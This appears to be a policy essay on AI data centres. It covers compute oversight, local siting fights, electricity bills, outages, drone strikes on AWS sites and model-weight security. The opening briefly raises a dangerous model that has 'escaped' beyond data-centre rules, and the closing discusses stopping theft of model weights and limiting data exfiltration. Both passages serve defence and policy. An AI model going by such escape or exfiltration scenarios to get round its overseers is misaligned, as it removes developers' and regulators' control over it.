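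Finished models are harder to oversee than models in training. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments have to oversee training because one copy of a model runs on little hardware, and thieves could run a stolen copy almost anywhere. So rules for large data centres can't do much once a dangerous model has escaped. Governments can still use those rules to identify companies that run millions of copies at once, because no small site can run that many.

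### Privacy and the power to switch chips off

Reports on sites with 100,000 chips would reveal trade secrets but very little about private individuals. The risk to privacy grows as reporting thresholds fall to cover smaller sites and as regulators ask what customers are doing. A hospital's AI provider, for example, might have to hand over records of when and how much the hospital used its models. Sastry and colleagues propose exempting small-scale computing and using monitoring that protects private data.

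Some proposals go further and would require chips to get regular permission to keep working, which would let a government shut down an illegal training run remotely. The same system would let a government disable a critic's computers, and a hacker who broke into it could stop thousands of data centres at once. Sastry and colleagues discuss dividing control, so that a risky training run would need approval from several parties. That would help if the parties were independent, but a president who appointed all of them could still abuse the system.

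Reporting and customer checks are much safer than an off switch, because a government can do less damage by misusing a list. They still need proper procedure. The November export rule took effect three days after its filing, although the public can comment until January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The speed may have stopped companies from stockpiling chips, but it also gave affected businesses little chance to point out mistakes before the rule took effect.

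### Does breaking up the owners make oversight harder?

Concentrated ownership makes AI easier to oversee. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a regulator could learn about most of it by contacting only those five. If thousands of small firms owned the same chips, the regulator would need far more staff and would still miss some of them. Policies that spread computing power to limit the influence of a few firms therefore also make oversight harder.

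Governments can break up the large owners without seriously weakening oversight, as long as most chips stay in large sites. If Google had to sell its cloud division, the buildings would stay where they are and the regulator would deal with six owners instead of five. Even twenty large owners would be manageable. Moving the chips into thousands of sites with a few hundred each would be much worse for oversight, because satellites and power records would no longer reveal them.

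Concentration also hinders oversight, because a few very rich companies can resist regulation. A regulator may know where every chip is and still be unable to make the owner comply. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against one of his chip bills.

### Sites outside the rules

Compute governance might restrain only private companies, and not governments that run their own data centres. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Any government could make a similar exception, and a company could then move a risky project into a classified cloud region, where the civilian regulator has no access.

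In a democracy, legislators and inspectors with security clearances could examine security agencies' data centres and publish totals without locations, but this would not reassure a rival government. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, each would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Satellites might find the buildings, but neither side would want foreign inspectors near its intelligence computers.

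The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model because it allows "managed access", under which a state can cover sensitive equipment while inspectors check for banned activity. At a data centre, inspectors might count chips and measure power use without seeing any data. They could also compare factory output with the register. If chipmakers produced 10 million chips and civilian owners could account for 9.5 million, at most 500,000 could be in secret sites. This comparison works only if every factory reports honestly, including those in China that supply Huawei.

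## Who decides where a site is built, and who bears its costs?

In the United States, a county or city usually decides whether a company may build a data centre on a given site. State agencies decide what the company pays for electricity, how much air pollution it may emit and whether it may fill in wetlands, but no single body reviews the whole project. The local government collects the property tax, while some of the costs fall on electricity customers hundreds of kilometres away, who have no say.

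### One site in Indiana, decision by decision

New Carlisle, the Amazon site that ranked first by power in early November 2026, is in St. Joseph County, Indiana. Amazon announced an $11 billion campus there in April 2024. Three county bodies later approved tax relief on a single day, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*. The package includes a 50% cut in property tax for ten years on 870 acres (3.5 square kilometres), and the county's development director put the net saving at about $1.9 billion. Amazon promised at least 1,000 jobs, so the relief could cost $1.9 million per job. The county's better argument is that half the tax on an $11 billion campus is far more than the full tax on farmland. The deal is therefore good if Amazon would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but officials could not know whether it would have.

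In December 2025 another developer asked the county council to rezone land near New Carlisle for a data centre, and the council refused. WVPE (2025) reports that no Republican voted for the rezoning, although the county Republican chair supported it. Many opponents lived nearby and had watched Amazon build.

Amazon's electricity comes from the utility Indiana Michigan Power. In February 2025 Indiana's utility regulator approved terms requiring new customers above 70 MW to sign up for at least 12 years and pay for at least 80% of the power they reserve.

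County agencies allowed Amazon and a General Motors project to take up to 24 million gallons (91 million litres) of groundwater a day, according to InkFreeNews' *Amazon, GM Projects In St. Joseph Raise Groundwater Concerns* (2025). A county commissioner told WVPE (2025) that consultants had judged 44 million gallons safe. But some household wells near the site ran dry that summer. Residents blamed Amazon's pumping, while the state's natural resources department blamed drought, as ABC57's *Silicon Prairie* reported. The department can stop a builder's pumping until the company provides other water, but only if it finds that the pumping caused the problem. Neighbours still had problems with their wells on 18 November 2026, according to ABC57's *Where's the Water?* Unless the drought continued, one dry summer is a weaker explanation for wells still failing a year later.

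Amazon applied in January 2025 to fill in wetlands. It later withdrew the application, and the state barred its contractors from working in wetlands (ABC57's *Citation for New Carlisle’s Amazon data center raises environmental concerns*). The work proposed in the new application, which the Indiana Department of Environmental Management (2026) published in June, would permanently affect 4.94 acres. The Hoosier Environmental Council (2026), a campaign group, says Amazon also wants approval for about an acre of damage it has already done without a permit. At a hearing in July, residents urged the state to refuse the permit because of such violations (ABC57's *Public voices concerns as Amazon seeks permit to impact wetlands*).

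The state also issues air permits for the backup diesel generators. In June 2026 it found that Amazon had violated two of these permits by installing two 1,600-kilowatt generators where it had approval for 1,500-kilowatt ones, and by starting equipment before filing the required paperwork. The state took no legal action, WVPE (2026) reports. By September the state was asking for public comments on a significant change to Amazon's operating permit (Indiana Department of Environmental Management, *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment*, 2026).

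These violations are fairly small. The order of the decisions is a bigger problem, because the state was still reviewing the wetlands for Amazon's third campus at New Carlisle months after the first buildings had opened. By then a refusal would have disrupted a project worth billions, so officials had a strong reason to approve it. Some developers face even fewer checks. Five Indiana data centres needed no federal water permits because a Supreme Court ruling had removed federal protection from wetlands on their sites (Gerber (2026), in *How 5 Indiana data centers avoided needing federal water permits*).

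### When a local refusal doesn't hold

Saline Township, Michigan (population 2,277), refused in 2025 to rezone land for a data centre. The developer, Related Digital, sued, arguing that the township had an industrial zoning category that would permit data centres but had set aside no land for it, which Michigan law can treat as illegal "exclusionary zoning" (Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*).

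The township settled in October and let the project go ahead. The terms include $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for community projects (Planet Detroit, 2025), or about $6,100 per resident. The township also won protections for its water. It might have got less if it had simply approved the project, but it was negotiating under the threat of a lawsuit it could hardly afford. A bill in Congress, the Local Control Protection Act, would protect local governments from such lawsuits.

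In Utah, the developer of Stratos, a proposed private data-centre campus, avoided county zoning through the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state authority for military land. Legislators created MIDA in 2007 to support development near bases, according to Utah Public Radio's *How Utah policy changes cleared a path for Stratos data center project* (2026). The governor's economic development office referred Stratos to MIDA in January 2026 (Knox and Cabrera, *5 things to know about MIDA*, 2026). The project is backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary and has a project area of 40,000 acres (160 square kilometres) near the Great Salt Lake.

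State law required the consent of Box Elder County, which its commissioners gave on 4 May, though one said they had been the last to know about the plan (KUER's *Box Elder’s commissioners felt their hands were tied* (2026)). The agreement gives MIDA control of land use at the site for 50 years, so county zoning no longer applies. In June the commissioners paused all future data centres in unincorporated parts of the county, but the pause does not cover Stratos (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026).

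Residents asked for a referendum, and the county refused. *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters* (Banta, 2026) describes the court case that followed, which depends partly on whether the commissioners' decision was "administrative", because Utah voters can overturn a local law by referendum but not an administrative act. In its *FAQ on Stratos Project*, the Utah Governor's Office replies to critics that the buildings would cover only a fraction of the area and that the project would bring thousands of construction jobs.

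The NSA did not need MIDA's zoning powers to build its own data centre in Utah. Under the US Constitution, states and cities can't regulate federal activities unless Congress agrees, so a city can't use zoning to stop a federal agency from building on a military base. Congress has agreed to some state control. For example, federal sites must generally follow state air-pollution rules, although the president can exempt them. There is a reasonable case for this immunity, since otherwise a single town could block a national defence project. It is much harder to justify a similar exemption for a commercial campus.

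### How much electricity data centres use

A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres had used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity. It expects them to use 945 TWh in 2030, roughly as much as Japan uses, and its scenarios for 2035 range from 700 to 1,700 TWh.

| US estimate or forecast | Year | Data centres' share of US electricity |
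|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 2023 | 4.4% (176 TWh) |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 2028 | 6.7–12% (325–580 TWh) |
| Electric Power Research Institute | 2030 | 9–17% |

The last row comes from a 2026 forecast that Quartz (2026) cites. That forecast is 60% higher than the institute's forecast two years earlier, because developers have announced so many new projects. Many of those projects may never open. Hiatt reports that developers had not broken ground by April 2026 on 60% of the capacity planned for 2027.

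National averages hide how concentrated the demand is. Data centres used about 26% of Virginia's electricity in 2023.

### How a data centre changes its neighbours' bills

Many American grids pay power plants for being available as well as for the electricity they produce. PJM, the grid that stretches from Illinois to North Carolina, buys this availability at auction and pays every winning plant the price of the most expensive one needed.

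Suppose a region needs 100,000 MW and can get it for $50 per MW per day, or $5 million a day. New data centres add 5,000 MW, and the owners of the extra plants ask for $150. At that price, the original customers pay $15 million a day, although their own demand hasn't changed.

Something similar happened in PJM's auction for the year from June 2025. Quartz cites an estimate that data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost, or 63% of the $14.7 billion total. Households could expect to pay about $18 more a month in western Maryland and $16 more in Ohio. New Carlisle, Indiana, is on the same grid, so a county's decision there can raise bills in Maryland. High prices should eventually lead companies to build more power plants, but buyers may wait up to seven years for a gas turbine.

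Shared grid costs also raise bills. If a utility spends $500 million on power lines for a data centre that never opens, it will usually try to recover the money from its other customers.

A new data centre can also lower bills, because most of a grid's costs don't depend on how much electricity people use. For example, a utility that spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 10 TWh has to charge customers 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that spending. A data centre that draws a steady 300 MW buys another 2.6 TWh a year. The network charge drops to 8.7 cents if serving the data centre adds $100 million a year to the utility's costs, but rises to 11.1 cents if it adds $400 million.

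Some evidence suggests that bills fall in practice. In 2025 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle found that electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand had grown most since 2019. But cheap electricity also attracts data centres, so low prices may have caused some of the growth in demand.

Hiatt and a colleague compared individual utilities. They found that when a utility's data-centre capacity doubles, its residential prices rise by 0.65%, or about 90 cents a month for a typical household. They found no significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of Americans. Wholesale prices near a new data centre rise more, by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the first year, which would add about $3 a month to a household's bill if the utility passed on the full increase.

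These small effects don't contradict the $16–18 in PJM. A capacity auction raises prices across a large region, including for utilities with no data centres, so a comparison between utilities mostly won't show the increase. Much of Hiatt's data also comes from years when grids had more spare capacity. Data centres have probably cost other customers little where there was plenty of spare power and a lot where there wasn't, and more of the country is now short of it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities expect data centres and cryptocurrency mining to raise the average American bill by 8% by 2030, and by over 25% in parts of Virginia.

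### Making large customers pay

A large-load tariff is a separate set of prices and conditions for very large electricity customers. Utah's 2025 law applies to customers of 100 MW or more. They must pay the extra cost of any grid upgrades needed to serve them, according to the Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026). If a new substation and line cost $200 million, a utility with a million customers might otherwise charge each customer $200, but under the Utah law the data centre pays. A 95 MW site would fall outside these rules, which gives developers a reason to stay just below the threshold.

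The law also lets a large customer buy directly from a power producer that isn't connected to the grid. Of the 2,600 MW of data centres under construction in Utah in April 2026, 1,700 MW would get their power this way or from generators on site. These data centres would add little to other customers' grid costs, but Utah's tariff would not apply to most of the new demand. Utah's regulator is studying a "flexible" tariff for large customers.

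Other states have added minimum payments. Virginia will charge large customers for at least 85% of the network capacity they reserve, so a data centre that reserves 200 MW but uses only 80 MW will still pay for 170 MW. This protects households if a developer exaggerates its needs or leaves early.

None of these rules does much to contain capacity prices, because a data centre that pays for every wire it uses can still make generating capacity scarce. Texas goes further by making customers above 75 MW cut their use in an emergency. PJM's independent market monitor has urged regulators to block new data centres from the grid indefinitely. A block would protect other customers but also push developers towards generating their own power.

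By July 2026, 187 utilities, cooperatives and developers had joined a voluntary White House pledge on electricity costs. In August, a bill supported by Google and Microsoft to protect other customers from data centres' costs was awaiting a House vote.

### Turbines, water, jobs and taxes

On-site generation pollutes the local air instead of raising electricity bills. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran dozens of gas turbines at the first Colossus site without air permits, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need them. In July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15 turbines, which xAI said it would fit with pollution controls.

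A 100 MW data centre uses about 2 million litres of water a day, as much as 6,500 households, according to the Gardner Policy Institute. At that rate, Amazon's New Carlisle site would use about 44 million litres a day when finished, half of what the county allows the site and General Motors combined, but it should need less because Amazon cools the buildings mainly with outside air. Operators also point to closed-loop systems, which reuse the same water but often need more electricity.

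Data centres create many construction jobs but few permanent ones. At Eagle Mountain in Utah, the developer QTS promises over 2,000 construction jobs and over 100 permanent ones. Illinois requires 20 jobs for its tax incentive, and 22 of the 27 data centres that received it created exactly 20.

Hiatt counts 38 states with tax breaks for data centres. Texas gives up $3.3 billion a year. Operators say they still pay large amounts of property tax. This is often true, but that money goes to the host county, while the state loses the sales tax. Arizona, Illinois and Ohio paused their incentives in 2026. A state that stops offering them may lose projects to its neighbours, so a joint agreement to stop would work better than each state acting alone.

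### What the public may know

Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Developers have a good reason for secrecy at first, because landowners would raise their prices if they knew Amazon was buying. That reason disappears once the developer has secured the land, which normally happens before the council votes. Officials could keep the early talks secret and still require the developer to disclose its tenant, power demand and water use some months before any vote. The tenant matters because its credit and plans affect whether the site's bills will still be paid in ten years.

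Few states require this. Oklahoma banned agreements that hide data centres' water use in 2026, but Utah's legislature rejected a broader ban in March.

Electricity contracts are routinely secret too, according to a Harvard review of 40 cases cited by Hiatt. On 18 December 2025 Michigan's utility regulator approved two contracts to supply 1.4 GW to the Saline site without holding a full hearing. The state's attorney general appealed in April (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Files Appeal of MPSC Approval*, 2026). Campaign groups have also appealed, complaining about an "extraordinary wall of redactions" (Earthjustice, *Groups Ask Court to Overturn Rushed Approval*). The regulator attached conditions to its approval, but outsiders who can't see the price can't check whether it covers the cost of serving the site.

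Since 2024, a broader EU rule has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report each site's energy and water use every year. Only about a third of these sites reported in the first round. The European Commission publishes totals but keeps figures for individual sites confidential, so a Dublin resident can't look up the data centre next door. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt from reporting.

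### Pauses, ballots and the push for speed

By August 2026 most US states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Palm Beach County in Florida unanimously approved a one-year pause in September (Dorsainvil, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*). In November, *St. Johns County bans data centers for at least a year* (Hertz, 2026) reported that the county had become the third in north-east Florida to impose a pause. Bulloch County in Georgia extended its pause by six months on 1 December (Statesboro Herald, 2026, *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months*).

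State legislatures have been more cautious. Hiatt lists 15 states that considered a pause in 2026. By August only New York had one in force, by order of the governor. Six of the other proposals had failed, and Maine's governor had vetoed another.

The number of pauses overstates how much development they stop. Grand County in Utah had no application pending when it adopted one. In Iron County, also in Utah, one project went ahead under the old rules and another of 1.5 GW is on hold. According to Data Center Watch figures cited by Hiatt, local opposition cancelled or delayed $130 billion of projects in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $156 billion in all of 2025. These totals include projects that may still open.

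A pause on new data centres is reasonable where the zoning code doesn't mention them, because officials need time to write rules. But it won't protect residents from higher capacity prices if the developer builds in another county on the same grid.

To get data centres built faster, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to speed up environmental reviews for those above 100 MW and to offer federal land. The order can't override county zoning on private land, so it matters most for projects that need federal permits or use federal sites.

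Voters have mostly backed limits on data centres when asked. In Monterey Park, California, 86% voted for a permanent ban, the first enacted by voters in any American city, and several other places approved restrictions on 3 November. In Utah, two Box Elder County commissioners and the president of the state Senate lost their primaries over the Stratos project, according to *A Private Data Center Got Labeled a Military Project* in The BL:UF, a newsletter critical of the project, though other issues may have contributed. The developer had withdrawn two water applications after more than 3,700 protests, but KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* found that the project was still advancing despite three lawsuits.

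## What happens when a very large data centre fails or is attacked?

Large operators can usually keep a service running when one machine, power line or building fails, because a backup takes over. Backups help much less when a single cause affects all of them at once. In October 2025 a software fault disrupted a whole region of Amazon's cloud for over 14 hours, and drone strikes in the Gulf in March 2026 led to the permanent loss of customers' data.

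### Batteries, zones and copies

If the grid fails, batteries keep the servers running for a few minutes until diesel generators start. Cloud providers also divide each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. The zones serve as backups for one another, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). The zones are far enough apart that a fire in one shouldn't reach the next, but close enough to copy data between them almost instantly.

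A customer can also pay for a copy in another region. Copies sent over long distances lag behind the original, so a retailer whose last update left ten minutes before a failure loses ten minutes of orders. A backup preserves only the data, so the customer also needs standby servers to resume work quickly.

Zones protect well against unrelated failures. If each of three zones is out of action 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and their failures are unrelated, two or more will be down together for only about a minute and a half a year. A software fault that stops all three for 14 hours once a decade would add an average of 84 minutes a year, over 50 times as much.

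### Amazon's missing address

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 20 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many customers and other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) traces the outage to the software that manages DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses.

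One program regularly draws up a plan of which addresses DynamoDB should use. Three others, each in a different zone, apply the plans, so that losing one zone doesn't stop the updates. That night one of the three was unusually slow and was still applying an old plan when another finished applying a newer one. The slow program had checked that its plan was up to date only before it started, so it overwrote the new addresses with old ones. Just then, the other program was deleting outdated plans, including the one the slow program had put back into use. This left DynamoDB's main address record empty, and the software could not repair it.

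Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses by 5:25 a.m., but most of the disruption came later. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them during the outage. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once, which took so long that the attempts timed out and had to start again. AWS had no set procedure for this, so its engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system.

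Servers already in use kept running, but customers could not reliably start new ones until the afternoon. A backlog of network settings also made healthy equipment look faulty, so automatic checks took it out of service. Most services had recovered by 5:20 p.m., 14 and a half hours after the outage began.

Some of the effects were worldwide. Many customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because Redshift looked up their accounts in Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but incorrect account data then locked out legitimate customers. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage* (2025).

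Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. InfoQ (2025) reports that engineers debated afterwards whether to spread their work across regions or leave the public cloud. AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it.

### A fire in South Korea

The National Information Resources Service in Daejeon ran much of the South Korean government's computing. On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were replacing the batteries in a fifth-floor server room. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the fire destroyed 384 batteries and took nearly 22 hours to put out.

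The fire destroyed 96 computer systems, and the centre shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to BEST Magazine. The government later raised its count of affected systems from 647 to 709. People could not use mobile identity cards or the main public-services website, and had trouble booking cremations. Automated reporting of infectious diseases also stopped.

Of the 96 destroyed systems, 95 had backups, but none had standby servers. Only 28 of the 647 systems had standby servers, according to figures from a member of parliament in Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). The government therefore had to find or build new places to run most of the destroyed systems, and restoring everything took 95 days.

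The exception was G-Drive, where officials kept their working files. The fire destroyed 858 terabytes of them, and there was no other copy (Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*). At the 2013 disk price of about $100,000 per petabyte, enough disks for a second copy would have cost around $86,000. A secure site and staff would have added to that, but the cost does not justify having no backup.

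South Korea's state auditors blamed bad management for a 2025 data centre fire, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The main contractor had passed the battery work through another company to two unlicensed firms, which did not cut the power to the battery rack. Five months earlier, an official at the centre had refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone. During the fire, staff asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment.

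The auditors estimated the damage, including the cost to society, at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), almost six times the centre's own estimate. Parliament has since approved 392.4 billion won for recovery equipment, standby systems, cloud services and a gradual move out of the ageing Daejeon site (Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*).

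### Drone strikes in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded with strikes on neighbouring countries. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* dates the first strikes on Amazon's sites to 1 March, while *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) dates them to 2 March. AWS said that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that one had landed near another in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from firefighting caused further damage (Fortune, 2026).

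*Clouds of war* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting such commercial data centres. It counts all three sites as targets, but the damage in Bahrain may have been accidental, according to an article in Just Security. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March (Moffet and Travers, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026).

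People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again later in March (Capacity, *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity*, 2026). The loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline.

On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE's three zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS gave no date for restoring either region and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

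Zones are designed for a disaster that strikes one place, but an enemy can choose to strike several. A backup in a neighbouring region may also be too close. A company in the UAE that kept its only backup in Bahrain could have lost both copies in the same war. Laws that require data to stay in the country can prevent customers from keeping a safer copy abroad.

### Would many small sites be safer?

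The case for moving many organisations onto one large cloud depends on whether the aim is fewer failures or smaller ones. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each run their own server room, which fails for ten hours a year. They lose 10,000 hours of service in total, but on average about one of them is down at any moment. If they all move to one cloud that fails for five hours a year, each has half as much downtime, but all 1,000 lose service at the same time.

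Even if each organisation prefers the cloud, the public has reason to worry. If one hospital's records system fails, ambulances can go to another hospital, unless every hospital in the city uses the same system. Because Amazon and Microsoft together dominate basic cloud services, a fault at either one can affect many organisations that believe they have nothing in common.

Large providers probably handle ordinary failures better than most customers could on their own, because they have engineers on duty at night and several zones to switch between. Public figures are not enough to confirm this. AWS publishes reports only on failures with a broad impact, so these don't show how often an ordinary customer loses service. Large failures do recur, as DynamoDB had also failed in the same region in September 2015 (AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*).

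Smaller sites would have helped most in South Korea, where one fire could not have stopped 709 systems if they had been spread across ten buildings. A standby site would have helped even more, because splitting up the systems would still have left G-Drive without a copy. In the Gulf, spreading the servers over more buildings would have reduced the damage from each strike, but customers needed copies outside the war zone more than smaller buildings inside it. Smaller sites would not have prevented the Virginia outage if they had run the same software. Protecting against that kind of fault requires different software or separately run regions, which means extra engineering for customers.

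Smaller sites can also make spare capacity cheaper, as Church and colleagues argued in 2008. A service that needs 1,000 MW even after losing any one site requires 2,000 MW of capacity if it uses two sites, but only 1,100 MW if it uses eleven sites of 100 MW each. This is a disadvantage of gigawatt AI sites. A training run can save its progress and resume after a power cut, but a chatbot needs working accelerators immediately, and few companies have hundreds of thousands of spare accelerators.

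### When an army uses the same building

Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would offer the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. According to a Just Security article, a centre that processes military intelligence would easily meet the first condition. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon would not be enough to meet it, because the condition depends on how an army uses, or plans to use, that particular building.

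There is no public evidence that any army used the Gulf data centres that Iran hit. The Pentagon generally requires cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, though officials can allow exceptions. If no army was using the sites or about to use them, the attacks were unlawful. Iranian media said the aim was to find out what role the centres played, but an attacker has to establish that before striking.

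If an army uses part of a data centre, the whole building can become a target under the dominant legal view, a lawyer told The Intercept (2026). Backups elsewhere don't change this, but a Just Security article argues that they reduce the advantage of an attack. This matters because the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with that advantage.

Lawyers disagree about which harm an attacker must count. The United States and Israel treat a building that can't be attacked in parts as a single military object, so they don't count harm to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross says attackers must count those servers and try to spare them. The Red Cross view suits data centres better, since one military customer might share a building with thousands of civilian ones. Even under that view, losing access to a bank account doesn't count unless it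 leads to physical harm such as hunger. Lawyers also dispute whether lost data counts as damage to an object.

Civilian customers have almost no way to judge this risk, because their provider won't tell them whether an army uses the same building. Governments have a duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks where feasible, and could do so by keeping military work in separate buildings, as classified cloud regions do. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre. Access controls and encryption keep military data separate, but they don't protect civilian servers in the same building from fire. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, warn that many companies can't yet physically separate military and civilian systems. A government that can't separate them completely could at least keep military work out of buildings that serve hospitals and banks.

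### Rules for critical suppliers

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes growing calls to treat data centres as critical infrastructure. Britain has done so since September 2024. This status brings government help in an emergency but few legal duties by itself. A bill the government introduced in November 2025 sets out security and reporting duties for most data centres of 1 MW or more.

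The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage risks and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. A stricter law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, protects the financial sector. In November 2025 EU supervisors named 19 technology suppliers as critical under that law, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

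Supervisors can inspect these suppliers. If a supplier withholds information, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide sales for each day of delay, which would be about $5 million at AWS's current sales. Supervisors can only recommend technical changes, but national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using a supplier. Such an order would be hard to enforce because moving a large bank to another cloud can take years.

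Britain has similar powers over "critical third parties" that supply the financial sector. Its rules took effect in January 2025 but apply only to suppliers the Treasury names, and it had named none by the time of the Virginia outage that October.

Such rules can require a supplier to test its recovery plans, which might have exposed the missing procedure at AWS, but they can't stop a drone attack. Protective status can also make a site less safe if it keeps safety inspectors out, as it did in Daejeon.

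### Guarding AI models against theft

An attacker may want to steal an AI model instead of stopping the service. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, sets out five security levels.

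| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was not yet possible and would take at least five years to reach, with help from security agencies. On that estimate, no company will reach it before 2029.

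As of late 2026, companies don't publish enough for outsiders to place them on RAND's scale of security levels. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but said they did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. That is close to level 3, but falls short on insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels as goals, up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but this doesn't mean the company has reached them.

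One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave its systems. If no more than 1 gigabyte an hour could leave unnoticed, a thief would need 83 days to copy a 2-terabyte model.

Developers also depend on the companies that host their models for security. OpenAI's models at Abilene run on Oracle's servers in a building that Crusoe operates, so all three companies have to keep intruders out. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. That conflicts with the usual protection against outages, because each backup site for a chatbot needs its own copy of the weights.
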